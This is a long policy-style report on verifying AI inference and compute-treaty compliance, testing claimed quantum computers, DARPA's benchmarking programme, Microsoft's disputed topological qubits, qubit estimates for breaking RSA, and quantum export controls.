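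| Size of a proof | about 19 MB | about 110 to 500 MB |
| Covers by default | one token | the whole reply |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because each team compared its system with a different way of running a different model. Sable also proves a whole-number version of the model. On one of its test models, that version chose the same next token as the ordinary version 86 per cent of the time.

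FlashProve may not be the first system to reach this scale. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher, claims that his system can prove that an unmodified commercial service computed its replies correctly, even with floating-point arithmetic and random choices, without revealing the model's weights. If this is right, it would remove the main obstacle to using such proofs. He reports formal proofs of the system's security and no false rejections in almost 4 million checks on five models. The checks show that honest work passes, but not how much a cheat could hide within the permitted rounding. The preprint dates from November 2026, so other specialists have had little time to examine it.

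### Work that nobody declared

A company could supply a valid proof of inference for every reply its service gives while carrying out a forbidden training run elsewhere. No proof would fail, because nobody would submit the training run for proof. *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (PYMNTS, 2026), an account of Anthropic's announcement, quotes the company's suggestion that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning rules on how fast AI advances. Such rules are likely to be mostly about training, so the proofs could help only in combination with other evidence.

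Proofs can at least help inspectors account for a site's chip-hours. Suppose they confirm that the 10,000-chip site answered as many questions as its owner declared. Inspectors still have to decide how many chip-hours those answers needed. If the owner's figure of 16 million is right, 5.6 million chip-hours are unexplained. But if efficient software could have done the job in 12 million, the unexplained time rises to 9.6 million, which is more than the 6.9 million that the forbidden run in the earlier example would need. Inspectors therefore need their own estimate of the fewest chip-hours that each kind of declared job could take.

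These checks don't cover chips missing from the register. The best evidence about those chips may come from the people who work with them.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose a six-layer scheme that combines technical and human evidence. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, network taps and sensors such as power meters, with recomputation to check the declared work. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues intend each layer, once fully developed, to be able to verify compliance on its own.

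Whistleblowing could start soonest, because it needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues favour programmes that are narrow in scope and not public, so that an employee can report a possible violation without exposing unrelated secrets. How well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 200 employees know about it and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. In practice employees don't decide independently, since a government that frightens one of them will probably frighten them all. A report may also be mistaken or malicious, so it should lead to an inspection before any accusation.

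Inspectors can interview engineers without waiting for anyone to volunteer information. They can question them separately about the same weeks of work and check their accounts against each other, the usage records and the electricity bills. Staff who have rehearsed a story may still avoid detection, particularly if only a few people are involved. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent and may find undeclared sites, but they often can't share their evidence.

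Having several layers helps because they can fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the six has a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one layer catches it is 98 per cent. If the layers share a weakness that makes them always fail together, the chance stays at 50 per cent, however many layers there are.

The paper calls its layers "largely independent", which seems fair for the scheme as a whole but less so for some pairs. For instance, taps and power meters may both rely on a trusted cluster to analyse their results. If they share a cluster, compromising it would undermine both. Whistleblowing and interviews are both weak against a small, loyal team. A state choosing only two layers would do better to combine a technical one with a human one.

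Extra layers of verification raise the risk of a false alarm, just as extra inspections do, so inspectors should treat an alarm from one layer as a reason to check the others.

### How soon states could rely on these methods

Private investors have begun to fund proofs of inference. In August 2026, the start-up Attestable announced $20 million in early funding and wrote that practical zero-knowledge proofs were considered impossible until it solved the problem. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable's published speeds are early results from a single chip, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and the same kind of conversion to whole numbers. Infobae reports that Attestable hasn't released its code, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

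Anthropic is more cautious about its own work, describing FlashProve as a research prototype that it won't maintain. Ticong found no announced plan to use the prototype in Anthropic's commercial services.

Baker and colleagues are even more cautious about the technical layers as a whole. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research has progressed substantially. They say the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Other researchers disagree about whether verification must wait for years of research or could start sooner with more inspectors on site.

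Much of this disagreement is about who might be cheating. A business that suspects a reseller of substituting a cheaper model faces an opponent with a small budget and no control over the chip's design, and existing prototypes are close to solving its problem. A regulator could probably try random proofs on a public-weight model now, if the provider agreed to serve the whole-number version. Rival states must each assume that the other will spend billions of dollars on deception and may make its own chips. No technical method is ready for that case, and nobody has good grounds for predicting when one will be.

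The money isn't going mainly to what those states would need. *AViD Workshop 2026* observes that developers have their own reasons to want verifiable inference, which protects their models from insiders and tampering. There is no comparable market for proof that nobody has secretly trained a model, so network taps, trusted clusters and power modelling will depend largely on public or charitable funds. Baker and colleagues suggest national AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA as possible funders. They also suggest pilot projects at willing companies and contests in which specialists try to defeat the equipment. The contests are especially important because all results so far come from teams testing their own systems, and a rival state won't accept a device on its maker's word.

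## Testing a claimed quantum computer

An inspector who doubts a proof about an AI model can always run the model again, but can't check a large quantum computer this way. The quantum computers most worth buying are those that ordinary computers can't simulate, so it is not obvious how an ordinary computer could check their answers.

Some problems have answers that are easy to check. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is right. The gap between finding and checking grows quickly with the size of the number. If a tester multiplies two secret primes to make a 600-digit number and a machine returns the primes, the tester can confirm the answer on a laptop without trusting the machine or its maker.

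The tester has to choose the number to be factored, because experimenters who already know the answer can use it to simplify the procedure, as they often did in early experiments that factored 15 and 21. The number must also be too large to factor with ordinary computers, which factored one of 250 digits in 2020. No known quantum computer is anywhere near large or reliable enough to pass such a test.

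Today's machines can do a different task, *random circuit sampling*. A circuit is a sequence of operations on qubits. The tester picks a circuit at random, and the machine runs it many times, returning a string of 0s and 1s each time. Some strings should appear more often than others, but working out which ones requires simulating the circuit, and no single string is right or wrong. This makes random circuit sampling very hard to check, and today's machines can't do the task that has an excellent check. Most tests of quantum computers try to get round this problem.

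### Errors in the parts

The simplest approach is to test the components. In *randomized benchmarking*, engineers apply random sequences of operations that should return a qubit to its starting state, and count how often it doesn't. They repeat this with longer and longer sequences, and calculate the average error per operation from how quickly the failure rate rises.

Rigetti, an American company, reports that its 108-qubit machine has a median accuracy of 99.5 per cent for operations on two qubits, according to Live Trading News' *Quantum Computing's Quarter* (2026). At that rate, the machine would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 200 such operations without an error, and a less than 1 per cent chance of completing 1,000. Useful algorithms need millions or billions of operations.

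A median also doesn't show how bad the worst parts of the chip are, and operations tend to go wrong more often when the whole chip is busy. When Google tested a 53-qubit processor in 2019, the error on two-qubit operations was about 0.36 per cent when they ran one at a time and 0.62 per cent when they ran together. A buyer should ask for the error rate measured with operations running together.

### Whether error correction works

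A more demanding test is to check whether a logical qubit's error rate falls as more physical qubits are used to encode it. The rate should fall if error correction works, but it will rise if the physical qubits are too error-prone.

Google's December 2024 result shows how to run this test. Its engineers built the same code in three sizes on one chip, and each step up in size cut the logical error rate by a factor of about 2.1. The largest version used 101 physical qubits and had an error rate of about 0.14 per cent per cycle of correction. If the same factor held for ten more steps, the error rate would fall to about one in a million, and the logical qubit would need about 1,457 physical qubits.

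It is far from certain that this condition will hold. With a simpler code, the same team found bursts of errors about once an hour that extra qubits didn't remove. The main experiment also only stored information in logical qubits, which is easier than calculating with them.

Live Trading News reports that in October 2026 the American company Quantinuum announced 99.9995 per cent logical fidelity on its Helios machine. If this figure reflects the error rate per operation, Helios could perform about 200,000 operations before the chance of an error-free run fell to 37 per cent, a thousand times more than Rigetti's physical figure allows. But a verifier needs to know which operation the figure describes, and whether the team discarded runs in which the machine had detected an error. Discarding runs is legitimate in short experiments, but in a long calculation the team might have to discard nearly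 all of them.

### A score for random circuits

*Cross-entropy benchmarking* tests the whole machine at once, using random circuit sampling. For each string the machine returns, the tester calculates on an ordinary computer the probability *P* that a perfect machine would return that string. The score for a machine with *n* qubits is

*F* = 2ⁿ × (average *P*) − 1

There are 2ⁿ possible strings, so a machine producing pure noise gets an average *P* of 1/2ⁿ and scores 0. A perfect machine returns the likely strings more often, which roughly doubles the average and gives a score of about 1.

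Google's 2019 machine scored about 0.002 on its hardest circuits, as if one string in 500 came from a perfect machine and the rest were noise. The random error in the score is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of strings, so a tester needs around 6 million strings to be very confident that the true score is above zero. Multiplying together the measured success rates of all the operations and readings in the circuit predicts a score of roughly 0.0015 to 0.002, which independently supports the result.

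Google could not calculate *P* for those circuits because they were too hard to simulate, so it calculated the score for simplified versions and extrapolated. It then claimed that its machine had done in 200 seconds what would take the best supercomputer 10,000 years.

IBM objected almost immediately that 2.5 days would be enough. By 2022, a Chinese team had done an equivalent task in about 15 hours with 512 ordinary GPUs. In 2024, another Chinese team used 1,432 GPUs and took less than 90 seconds, faster than the quantum computer.

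Google's machine had done what the company said it did, but the estimate of how long ordinary computers would take was wrong. Every claim of "quantum advantage" includes the claim that no ordinary computer could do the same job in a reasonable time. This is usually the weaker part, because it has to rule out methods that may not have been invented yet.

The pattern repeated in 2025, when D-Wave claimed in *Science* that its annealers, a specialised type of quantum machine, had simulated magnetic materials in minutes. It said a supercomputer would need nearly a million years. Groups in New York and Switzerland soon reproduced some of the work on ordinary computers. D-Wave replied that they hadn't matched its largest and hardest cases, so the dispute is now about which cases an ordinary computer must match to refute the claim.

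Larger quantum computers are harder for classical computers to match, because each extra qubit doubles the memory needed for a direct simulation. In March 2025, a Chinese team published results from random circuits on 83 qubits. Adding qubits also makes the score harder to verify, because the tester has to simulate the circuits too.

A 2025 experiment by JPMorgan Chase, Quantinuum and others eased this problem by setting a short time limit. The team sent fresh random circuits to a 56-qubit machine and required each answer within a few seconds. It then checked a sample of the answers on supercomputers, a task that could take days. A cheat would have had to simulate each circuit before the deadline. The method works only for circuits that are slow but still possible to simulate, and a state with enough secret computing power could beat the deadline.

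### Repeating the result elsewhere

Scientists normally check a surprising measurement by repeating it in another laboratory. This works poorly for random circuit sampling, because two perfect machines would return different strings. In October 2025, Google reported a calculation called Quantum Echoes, run on 65 qubits. Its result is a definite number that measures how far a small disturbance spreads through the qubits. Google said the calculation took about two hours and would take a leading supercomputer about three years.

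The company called the result verifiable because another quantum computer of the same quality should get the same number. That is an improvement, but it doesn't mean another machine has reproduced the result. The best machine for this test would use another kind of qubit and belong to a competitor, because two copies of one design may share a fault. Chemistry results could also be checked by comparing a calculated property of a molecule with a laboratory measurement. The three-year estimate is as open to challenge as the earlier ones.

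### Questions that catch an ordinary computer

In 2018, the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed that, in principle, an ordinary computer can check any calculation by a quantum computer without repeating it. Her protocol relies on cryptography and a series of questions. A simpler test from the same year, by Mahadev and four colleagues, shows the idea:

1. The tester sends the machine a mathematical function for which exactly two inputs give each output. Finding such a pair is extremely hard without a secret key, which the tester keeps.
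2. The machine applies the function to a superposition of all the inputs and measures the output. It reports this output and is left with a superposition of the two matching inputs.
3. The tester picks one of two questions at random. One asks for either of the inputs. The other asks for the result of a different measurement, which depends on both inputs together.
4. The tester uses the secret key to check the answer.

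A quantum computer can answer either question but not both, because measuring destroys the superposition. An ordinary computer's operator can save and restore its state. If the computer could answer each question reliably, the operator could ask the first, restore the state and ask the second, and the two answers together would break the cryptography. An ordinary computer can therefore answer at most about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, by preparing for the first and guessing when asked the second. Its chance of answering 50 in a row correctly is less than one in a million.

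In 2023, a team published the first run of such interactive tests, using a trapped-ion machine. The machine beat a limit like the 75 per cent one, but it used only about ten qubits, and an ordinary computer can easily break cryptography that small. A convincing test needs far more qubits and much lower error rates. Mahadev's full protocol, which checks that the machine did a particular calculation correctly, is even more demanding.

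| Test | Example on hardware | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Component errors | Rigetti, 108 qubits (2026) | Good parts may not make a good machine |
| Logical errors as the code grows | Google, 101 qubits (2024) | Tested storage, and larger sizes are extrapolated |
| Cross-entropy score | Chinese team, 83 qubits (2025) | Nobody can calculate the full score directly |
| Result another machine can repeat | Google, 65 qubits (2025) | Needs a second machine as good as the first |
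| Interactive questions | Trapped ions, about 10 qubits (2023) | Too small to rule out an ordinary computer |

For a government assessing a machine today, the logical error test is probably the most useful of the five, because it bears directly on whether the design can be scaled up. But all five tests measure existing machines, so none can directly test a company's promise of a useful machine by 2033.

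### DARPA's three stages

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which began in mid-2024, is the most developed attempt to judge such promises. In *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, Stoutimore (2025), who now runs the programme, describes it as checking each company's path to a utility-scale machine rather than tracking incremental improvements in the best machines. A utility-scale machine is one whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2025) adds that the agency will generally measure this value in dollars, and that companies should propose how to calculate it. DARPA has its own applications teams to estimate usefulness. Without them, a company could pass by being too optimistic about its customers.

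Companies applied by submitting a written abstract and giving a day-long presentation to American quantum experts, according to DARPA (2025). The selected companies then go through up to three stages.

**Stage A** lasts about six months and pays up to $1 million. The company describes the complete machine it wants to build. Stoutimore sets out how reviewers grade the concept on 50 criteria, in three groups: what the parts are and how they fit together, how the machine would work, and whether the company has the processes to build it. The criteria include qubits, noise, supply chains and cost. Each criterion gets one of five grades, from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Separate teams of physicists examine the riskiest questions in depth.

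**Stage B** lasts a year, and a company can receive up to $15 million. Reviewers examine the company's research and development plan, including the plan's risks and the prototypes the company would build to reduce them.

**Stage C** pays up to $300 million and varies in length. A government team tests whether the company can build the machine as designed and operate it as intended. DARPA plans for the team to evaluate components, subsystems and algorithms as the company develops them, partly in federal and state test facilities. IonQ, one of the companies in this stage, expects to submit several generations of its machines up to 2029, but most of its funding for the stage depends on future budgets. PsiQuantum had received awards of $32 million and then $125 million by July 2026, according to Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award*.

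By July 2025 the test team had more than 293 experts from 11 organisations besides DARPA. They did the work of 137.5 full-time staff, or roughly seven for each of the about 20 companies under review. The reviewers sign agreements on confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and DARPA may bar an organisation that helps with the testing from competing for development money.

On 8 October 2026 DARPA listed six companies in Stage C:

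- Atom Computing (neutral atoms)
- Diraq (electron spins in silicon)
- IBM (superconducting circuits)
- IonQ (trapped ions)
- Microsoft (topological qubits)
- PsiQuantum (particles of light)

Seven more were in Stage B and two in Stage A. Microsoft and PsiQuantum came from an earlier pilot programme for unusual designs and did not pass through the first two stages. Stoutimore says that, by conventional wisdom, neither had a serious chance.

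DARPA has become more confident that someone will build a utility-scale quantum computer by 2033. In March 2026, Stoutimore said in the agency's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality* (2026) that this "now seems likely." According to Stanciuc's *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (2026), Stoutimore told reporters in October that DARPA increasingly expects it.

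The programme formally estimates that at least one company is more likely than not to succeed, but any one company's chance could still be small. If 15 companies each had a 5 per cent chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 54 per cent. DARPA uses similar reasoning, basing its estimate on the obstacles differing between technologies and between companies. But the obstacles aren't entirely separate. For example, Stanciuc reports that Microsoft will supply Atom Computing with error-correcting codes, so a flaw in the codes could hurt both companies.

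### Microsoft's topological qubit

Microsoft has the most disputed claim in Stage C. Its design joins a very thin semiconductor wire to a superconductor. In theory, electrons can form a state called a *Majorana zero mode* at each end of the wire. The two ends together store information as *parity*, meaning whether the number of electrons is even or odd. A disturbance at one end shouldn't change the parity, so this kind of "topological" qubit might need much less error correction than others.

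In February 2025, Microsoft announced a chip called Majorana 1, built on these qubits, and published a paper in *Nature*. The company said publicly that it had found the Majorana, but it hasn't published that discovery in a peer-reviewed journal, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft's quantum computing technology called into question, again* (2026). The *Nature* paper instead reported a way to read parity in a single measurement. The journal's editors added a note to the published referees' reports saying that the results were not evidence of Majorana zero modes in the devices.

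Physicists have also disputed the narrower claim. Reading parity makes sense only if the wire has a superconducting gap, a range of energies in which electrons have no available states. Microsoft looked for one by measuring how the wire conducts electricity and analysing the data with its topological gap protocol. *Comment on “Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs–Al hybrid devices”* (Legg, 2025) showed that the protocol could label the same regions of the device as having a gap or not having one. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, told a meeting in March 2025 that the answer depended on the choice of measurements and input settings, the American Physical Society reported. In Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip*, another physicist credited Microsoft with impressive progress but said that many found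 its evidence for Majoranas underwhelming.

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the criticism in June 2026. In *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, Legg analysed wire data that the original paper had left out. The regions where Microsoft read parity looked disordered and gapless, and he found two errors in the company's analysis code, according to PostQuantum. He told Reuters that anyone who looks through a whole bakery will eventually find a face in the toast, which is the same false-alarm problem that inspectors have with large samples.

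Microsoft stands by its work, and *Nature* has not retracted the paper. In its reply, the company describes the protocol as a "practical tuning tool" for finding good places to put qubits. Chetan Nayak, who leads the hardware work, told Reuters that it makes no sense to doubt the protocol when Microsoft regularly uses it to set up chips that now carry out quantum operations.

The reply is a reasonable defence of the tool but also a partial concession, because a procedure can be good at finding promising spots on a chip without showing that the states there are topological. The aeroplane argument would be much stronger if Microsoft published the error rates of those operations and let outsiders measure them, since component tests work on any kind of qubit.

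A qubit needs two basic kinds of parity reading, called X and Z. In July 2025, Microsoft reported that the Z reading lasted 12.4 milliseconds on average before an error, and the X reading much less (The Quantum Insider, *Microsoft Shows Distinct Parity Lifetimes in Topological Qubit Prototype*, 2025). In June 2026 it announced Majorana 2, in which lead replaces aluminium as the superconductor and the Z reading lasts more than 20 seconds. PostQuantum (2026) calls this a real achievement in materials, but says that several prominent physicists thought it left their main objections unanswered. *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip* (Howlett, 2026) reports the same scepticism. Lead has about four times the superconducting gap of aluminium, which should keep out stray electrons whether or not the state is topological, so a long Z lifetime is only weak evidence that it is.

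The company's record also counts against it. *Nature* has retracted two earlier papers that Microsoft backed, and journals have attached warnings to two others. Microsoft says outside laboratories did the retracted work and that it didn't review the data before publication. Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh and another critic, argues that Microsoft lacks the long series of reliable experiments that rivals such as IBM and Quantinuum can point to.

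The public evidence shows that Microsoft can make and measure unusual devices with improving lifetimes, but not that these devices contain topological qubits. That could change quickly if an independent laboratory measured the devices, or if errors fell with longer wires as the theory predicts. Microsoft has promised a working quantum system by 2029, so others can judge the claim by then.

### What a place in Stage C tells an outsider

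DARPA knows more than the critics do because companies give it confidential data. It shares its results with other parts of the US government, but publishes only a list of company names, not its technical findings on each company.

How much Microsoft's place on that list should change an outsider's mind depends on how readily DARPA admits designs that don't work. Suppose an official puts the chance that Microsoft's technology works at 30 per cent. If DARPA would admit 90 per cent of designs that work and 40 per cent of those that don't, learning that Microsoft is in Stage C should raise the official's estimate to 49 per cent. If DARPA would instead admit 80 per cent of the designs that don't work, the estimate should rise only to 33 per cent. Nobody outside the programme knows whether 40 or 80 per cent is closer to the true rate. The higher figure may not be far off, since Stage C is meant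 to find out whether a design works, and a reviewer who wanted to avoid surprises would admit some designs that seemed unlikely to work.

Microsoft was still on the list more than three months after Legg's critique appeared in *Nature*. DARPA's reviewers may have seen data that resolve his objections, or they may not have finished testing, and an outsider can't tell which.

Other changes in the list are just as hard to interpret. A company drops off when it finishes a stage and returns only when it signs the next contract, so a missing company hasn't necessarily failed. Google joined Stage A in September 2025 and was still in it 13 months later, although the stage normally takes six months and Google's error-correction results are among the best published. Companies enter at different times, and the stages are not a ranking of them.

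Companies describe selection more favourably. IonQ's chief executive called it "a significant vote of confidence". IBM is more exact, describing Stage C as a process in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant machine. The US government isn't wholly neutral either. It has put $2 billion into quantum computing, and the Commerce Department announced $100 million for PsiQuantum in May 2026 while DARPA was reviewing the company. DARPA's reviewers may well be unaffected, but a foreign government would have to trust that this is so.

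DARPA doesn't expect to stop companies from releasing their own data, so a government or investor can ask a company for the measurements it gave to DARPA. The company's contract determines whether it may also share the reviewers' comments. A company might refuse for innocent commercial reasons, but a buyer doesn't have to assume that a secret review was favourable.

### Programmes in other countries

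France's PROQCIMA programme is the most similar to DARPA's. The French defence procurement agency launched it in 2024 with five French companies, and it aims to produce two French-designed prototypes of a universal quantum computer by 2032. Unlike DARPA's programme, it is a contest that eliminates companies, so its decisions should be easier for outsiders to interpret. But a government that has funded a national champion may be reluctant to find fault with it.

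In 2024, Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre paid seven companies a total of £30 million to build prototype machines for testing. Its staff can learn a lot by running the machines themselves, though mostly about current performance. In December 2025, Canada announced funding for four domestic companies and said its National Research Council would assess their technology.

These programmes overlap with the American one. Three of Canada's four companies, Nord Quantique, Photonic and Xanadu, are in DARPA's Stage B, and the French company Quandela joined Stage A in May 2026. DARPA accepts foreign companies that comply with American security and export rules. It may therefore hold the most thorough assessment of a Canadian or French company, and that company's own government has no automatic right to read it.

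A state with no programme can't recreate a team of 293 experts, but it can do several useful things cheaply. Many quantum computers are available over the internet. A few specialists at a university or a national measurement laboratory could rent time on them and run *mirror circuits*, which apply a random series of operations and then undo them. The tester knows what the final state should be, however many qubits the machine uses, and the rate of wrong answers shows how well the machine works as a whole. The tester should add random changes between the two halves so that the provider's software doesn't cancel them out.

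Mirror circuits measure the quality of an honest provider's machine, but a dishonest provider could calculate the expected answers on an ordinary computer. The tester can guard against this by sending random circuits with a short deadline, as in the 2025 experiment, or by visiting the machine. Small states could also share the cost of a test team and agree on a common set of tests, which would let them compare companies that prefer different measures.

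A state buying a machine has a stronger position because it can make payment depend on the results. Rigetti's forecast of about $20 million in revenue for 2026 assumes that C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre, will accept its machine in the fourth quarter, according to Live Trading News. A good contract would specify the error rates with the whole chip running, the number of logical qubits and the operations they must complete, and would let the buyer choose the test circuits after delivery. Passing these tests would not show whether the supplier can build a far larger machine by 2033.

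## Hidden quantum machines, export limits and new encryption

The companies in DARPA's programme want evaluators to believe in their machines, but a state that built a *code-breaking quantum computer*, one able to break today's public-key encryption, would want to keep it secret. Its rivals would keep sending secrets it could read only until they found out.

Public-key encryption lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. The most common kinds are RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve encryption, which relies on a related problem. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. Estimates of the quantum computer needed to run it usually take breaking RSA-2048, which uses 617-digit numbers, as the benchmark.

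### What could give the machine away

Only a few companies make some of the equipment that quantum computers need. *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security* (Kop, 2026) lists chokepoints in cooling equipment, isotopes, lasers and light detectors. Superconducting machines need refrigerators that use helium-3, a rare isotope, to cool to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero. A large unexplained order for these refrigerators would be a clue to a hidden machine, but physics laboratories buy them too, and a state could order through its universities or make its own. Machines that use neutral atoms need lasers and vacuum chambers instead, which have many other buyers.

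A quantum computer might fit inside an ordinary laboratory building, so satellites are less likely to spot its cooling plant than a large AI data centre's. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break codes, so analysts don't know what to look for.

Scientists are harder to hide than machines. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that a bomb project was probably under way. A similar silence about quantum computing would be weaker evidence today, because companies withhold results for commercial reasons and specialists often leave universities for start-ups. A careful state could also avoid such a silence by letting its scientists go on publishing their less important work.

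The most direct sign of a hidden quantum computer would be a rival acting on something it could have learned only by reading encrypted messages. Even then, a spy, a stolen key or a software flaw would usually be a more likely explanation. The computer's owner can also disguise what it knows. During the Second World War, Britain sent aircraft to "discover" convoys it had already located by reading enemy messages, and it kept the code-breaking secret until the 1970s.

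Analysts can combine the signs into a single estimate. Suppose an official puts the chance of a secret programme at 5 per cent, and each sign is twice as likely to appear if the programme exists. One sign raises the estimate to about 10 per cent, and three independent signs raise it to about 30 per cent, which justifies further investigation but is weak grounds for an accusation. The signs probably aren't independent, because a state that only wants a strong quantum industry will also buy refrigerators, recruit physicists and keep results to itself.

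### How large a machine to look for

In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million physical qubits could break an RSA-2048 key in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimated that fewer than a million qubits could do it in less than a week. He assumed the same hardware, a flat grid of qubits with one error per 1,000 operations, so the reduction in qubits came entirely from better methods.

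Much of the reduction in qubits came from changing the arithmetic. The older method kept whole 2,048-bit numbers in the machine, which took a little over 6,000 logical qubits. Gidney built on a 2024 method by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that works with the remainders after dividing by thousands of small primes and adds up an approximate answer as it goes. His version needs about 1,400 logical qubits.

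He also packed idle qubits more tightly. In his design, a logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits when in active use and 430 when in storage. With 1,280 logical qubits in storage, the design needs about 900,000 physical qubits in total. It would need about 2.1 million if the stored ones also took 1,352 each. A more compact way of preparing the special states used in the hardest operations saved further space.

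Some of this reduction came from using fewer qubits for longer. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is about 6.7 million qubit-days, and 900,000 qubits for five days is 4.5 million. The total work therefore fell by only about a third, even though the machine became more than 20 times smaller.

Gidney saw no way to make another tenfold cut without changing his assumptions about the hardware, but in 2026 other teams changed them. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses denser error-correcting codes that need links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) relies on atoms that the operator can move. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues base their estimate on superconducting circuits that strongly suppress "bit-flips", one of the two main kinds of error. Most of the team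 work for Alice & Bob, a French company that makes these circuits.

| Date | Physical qubits to break RSA-2048 | Running time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid |
| May 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | Flat grid |
| February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | Long-distance links |
| March 2026 | 10,000 or more | 10 to 100 times as long as for an elliptic-curve key | Movable atoms |
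| October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, almost no bit-flips |

The machines in the smaller estimates may be harder to build. The October figure requires each qubit to go about a century between bit-flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With an hour between bit-flips, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) leaves estimates like these out of its historical comparison because they assume different hardware. It notes that Pinnacle links each qubit to ten others and uses codes that nobody has simulated extensively. For breaking elliptic-curve keys, it considers half a million simpler qubits the more likely engineering path.

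The methods are also still improving. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau reworked Gidney's calculation in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. With 1,806 logical qubits, their version needs 46 per cent fewer of the most demanding operations than his best version with the same number, though the time saved depends on the hardware.

Any fixed limit on qubits can therefore quickly become outdated. Suppose that in June 2025 states had agreed to declare every quantum computer with more than 500,000 physical qubits, about half the best estimate at the time of the number needed to break codes. Within a year, published designs needed less than a fifth of that limit. Pappalardo and colleagues attribute the progress to algorithms, hardware and error correction. Of these, only new hardware is likely to leave much physical evidence. A better algorithm could enable a machine below the limit to break codes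 without any change to its hardware.

### Export limits counted in qubits

Governments have set fixed limits anyway, to control exports. Under a US Commerce Department rule of September 2024, a quantum computer needs an export licence if it has enough working qubits and a low enough error rate on two-qubit operations:

| Working physical qubits | Controlled if the average error is no more than |
|---|---|
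| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, would normally have agreed on such limits together. Krelina reports that Russia blocked the proposal in late 2023, so states acted one by one. Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada adopted similar limits in 2024, and the European Commission added quantum computers to the EU's common export control list in 2025. China has its own licensing rules for exports of quantum computers and cooling equipment.

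An official reviewing an export licence application must check how many qubits work and how often they fail. The maker supplies both figures, and how it measures errors can determine whether the machine needs a licence. A 1,500-qubit machine with the error rates of Google's 2019 processor would need one if the maker measured errors by running operations one at a time (0.36 per cent), but not if it ran them together (0.62 per cent). The official could ask a national laboratory to repeat the test before shipment, but better calibration after delivery might lower the error rate enough to bring the machine under the controls. Governments already struggle to find exported AI chips, even though those are standard products.

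The steps in the table produce odd results. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 per cent. The export limits don't cover it, but they would if it had two more qubits of the same quality. They also don't cover Rigetti's 108-qubit machine, which has an error rate of about 0.5 per cent.

According to Krelina, researchers and companies have complained that governments adopted the controls without fully explaining them. The lowest limit, 34 qubits, looks premature as a defence against code-breaking, because a single large server can simulate that many qubits with about 256 gigabytes of memory. A better argument for the limit is that the buyer of a 34-qubit machine with one error per 10,000 operations would learn how to build something larger. That argument supports controlling small, accurate machines, but it is much weaker for the bottom row of the table, which covers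 a 2,000-qubit machine however badly it works.

Ferrazzini (2025) warns in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* that licensing can slow research and complicate supply chains. Kop favours denying rivals the most sensitive technology, but wants each control to restrict trade no more than security requires. Even well-chosen limits can only delay a state that builds its own machine, and they do not reveal its progress to other governments.

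### Messages recorded today

Finding a hidden quantum computer would not protect messages that its owner had already copied. When two computers connect, an eavesdropper can record the public exchange that sets up the secret key and the encrypted data that follows. Years later, a quantum computer could work out the key from the recorded exchange and decrypt the data. Officials call this "harvest now, decrypt later".

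The cryptographer Michele Mosca added the number of years that information must stay secret to the number of years needed to change the encryption. If the total is more than the number of years until a code-breaking machine exists, some secrets will come out too early. For example, if information must stay secret for ten years, changing the encryption takes five years and the machine arrives in 12, everything sent in the last three years before the change is exposed too early. Inspectors who found the machine on the day it first ran would be too late to protect those messages.

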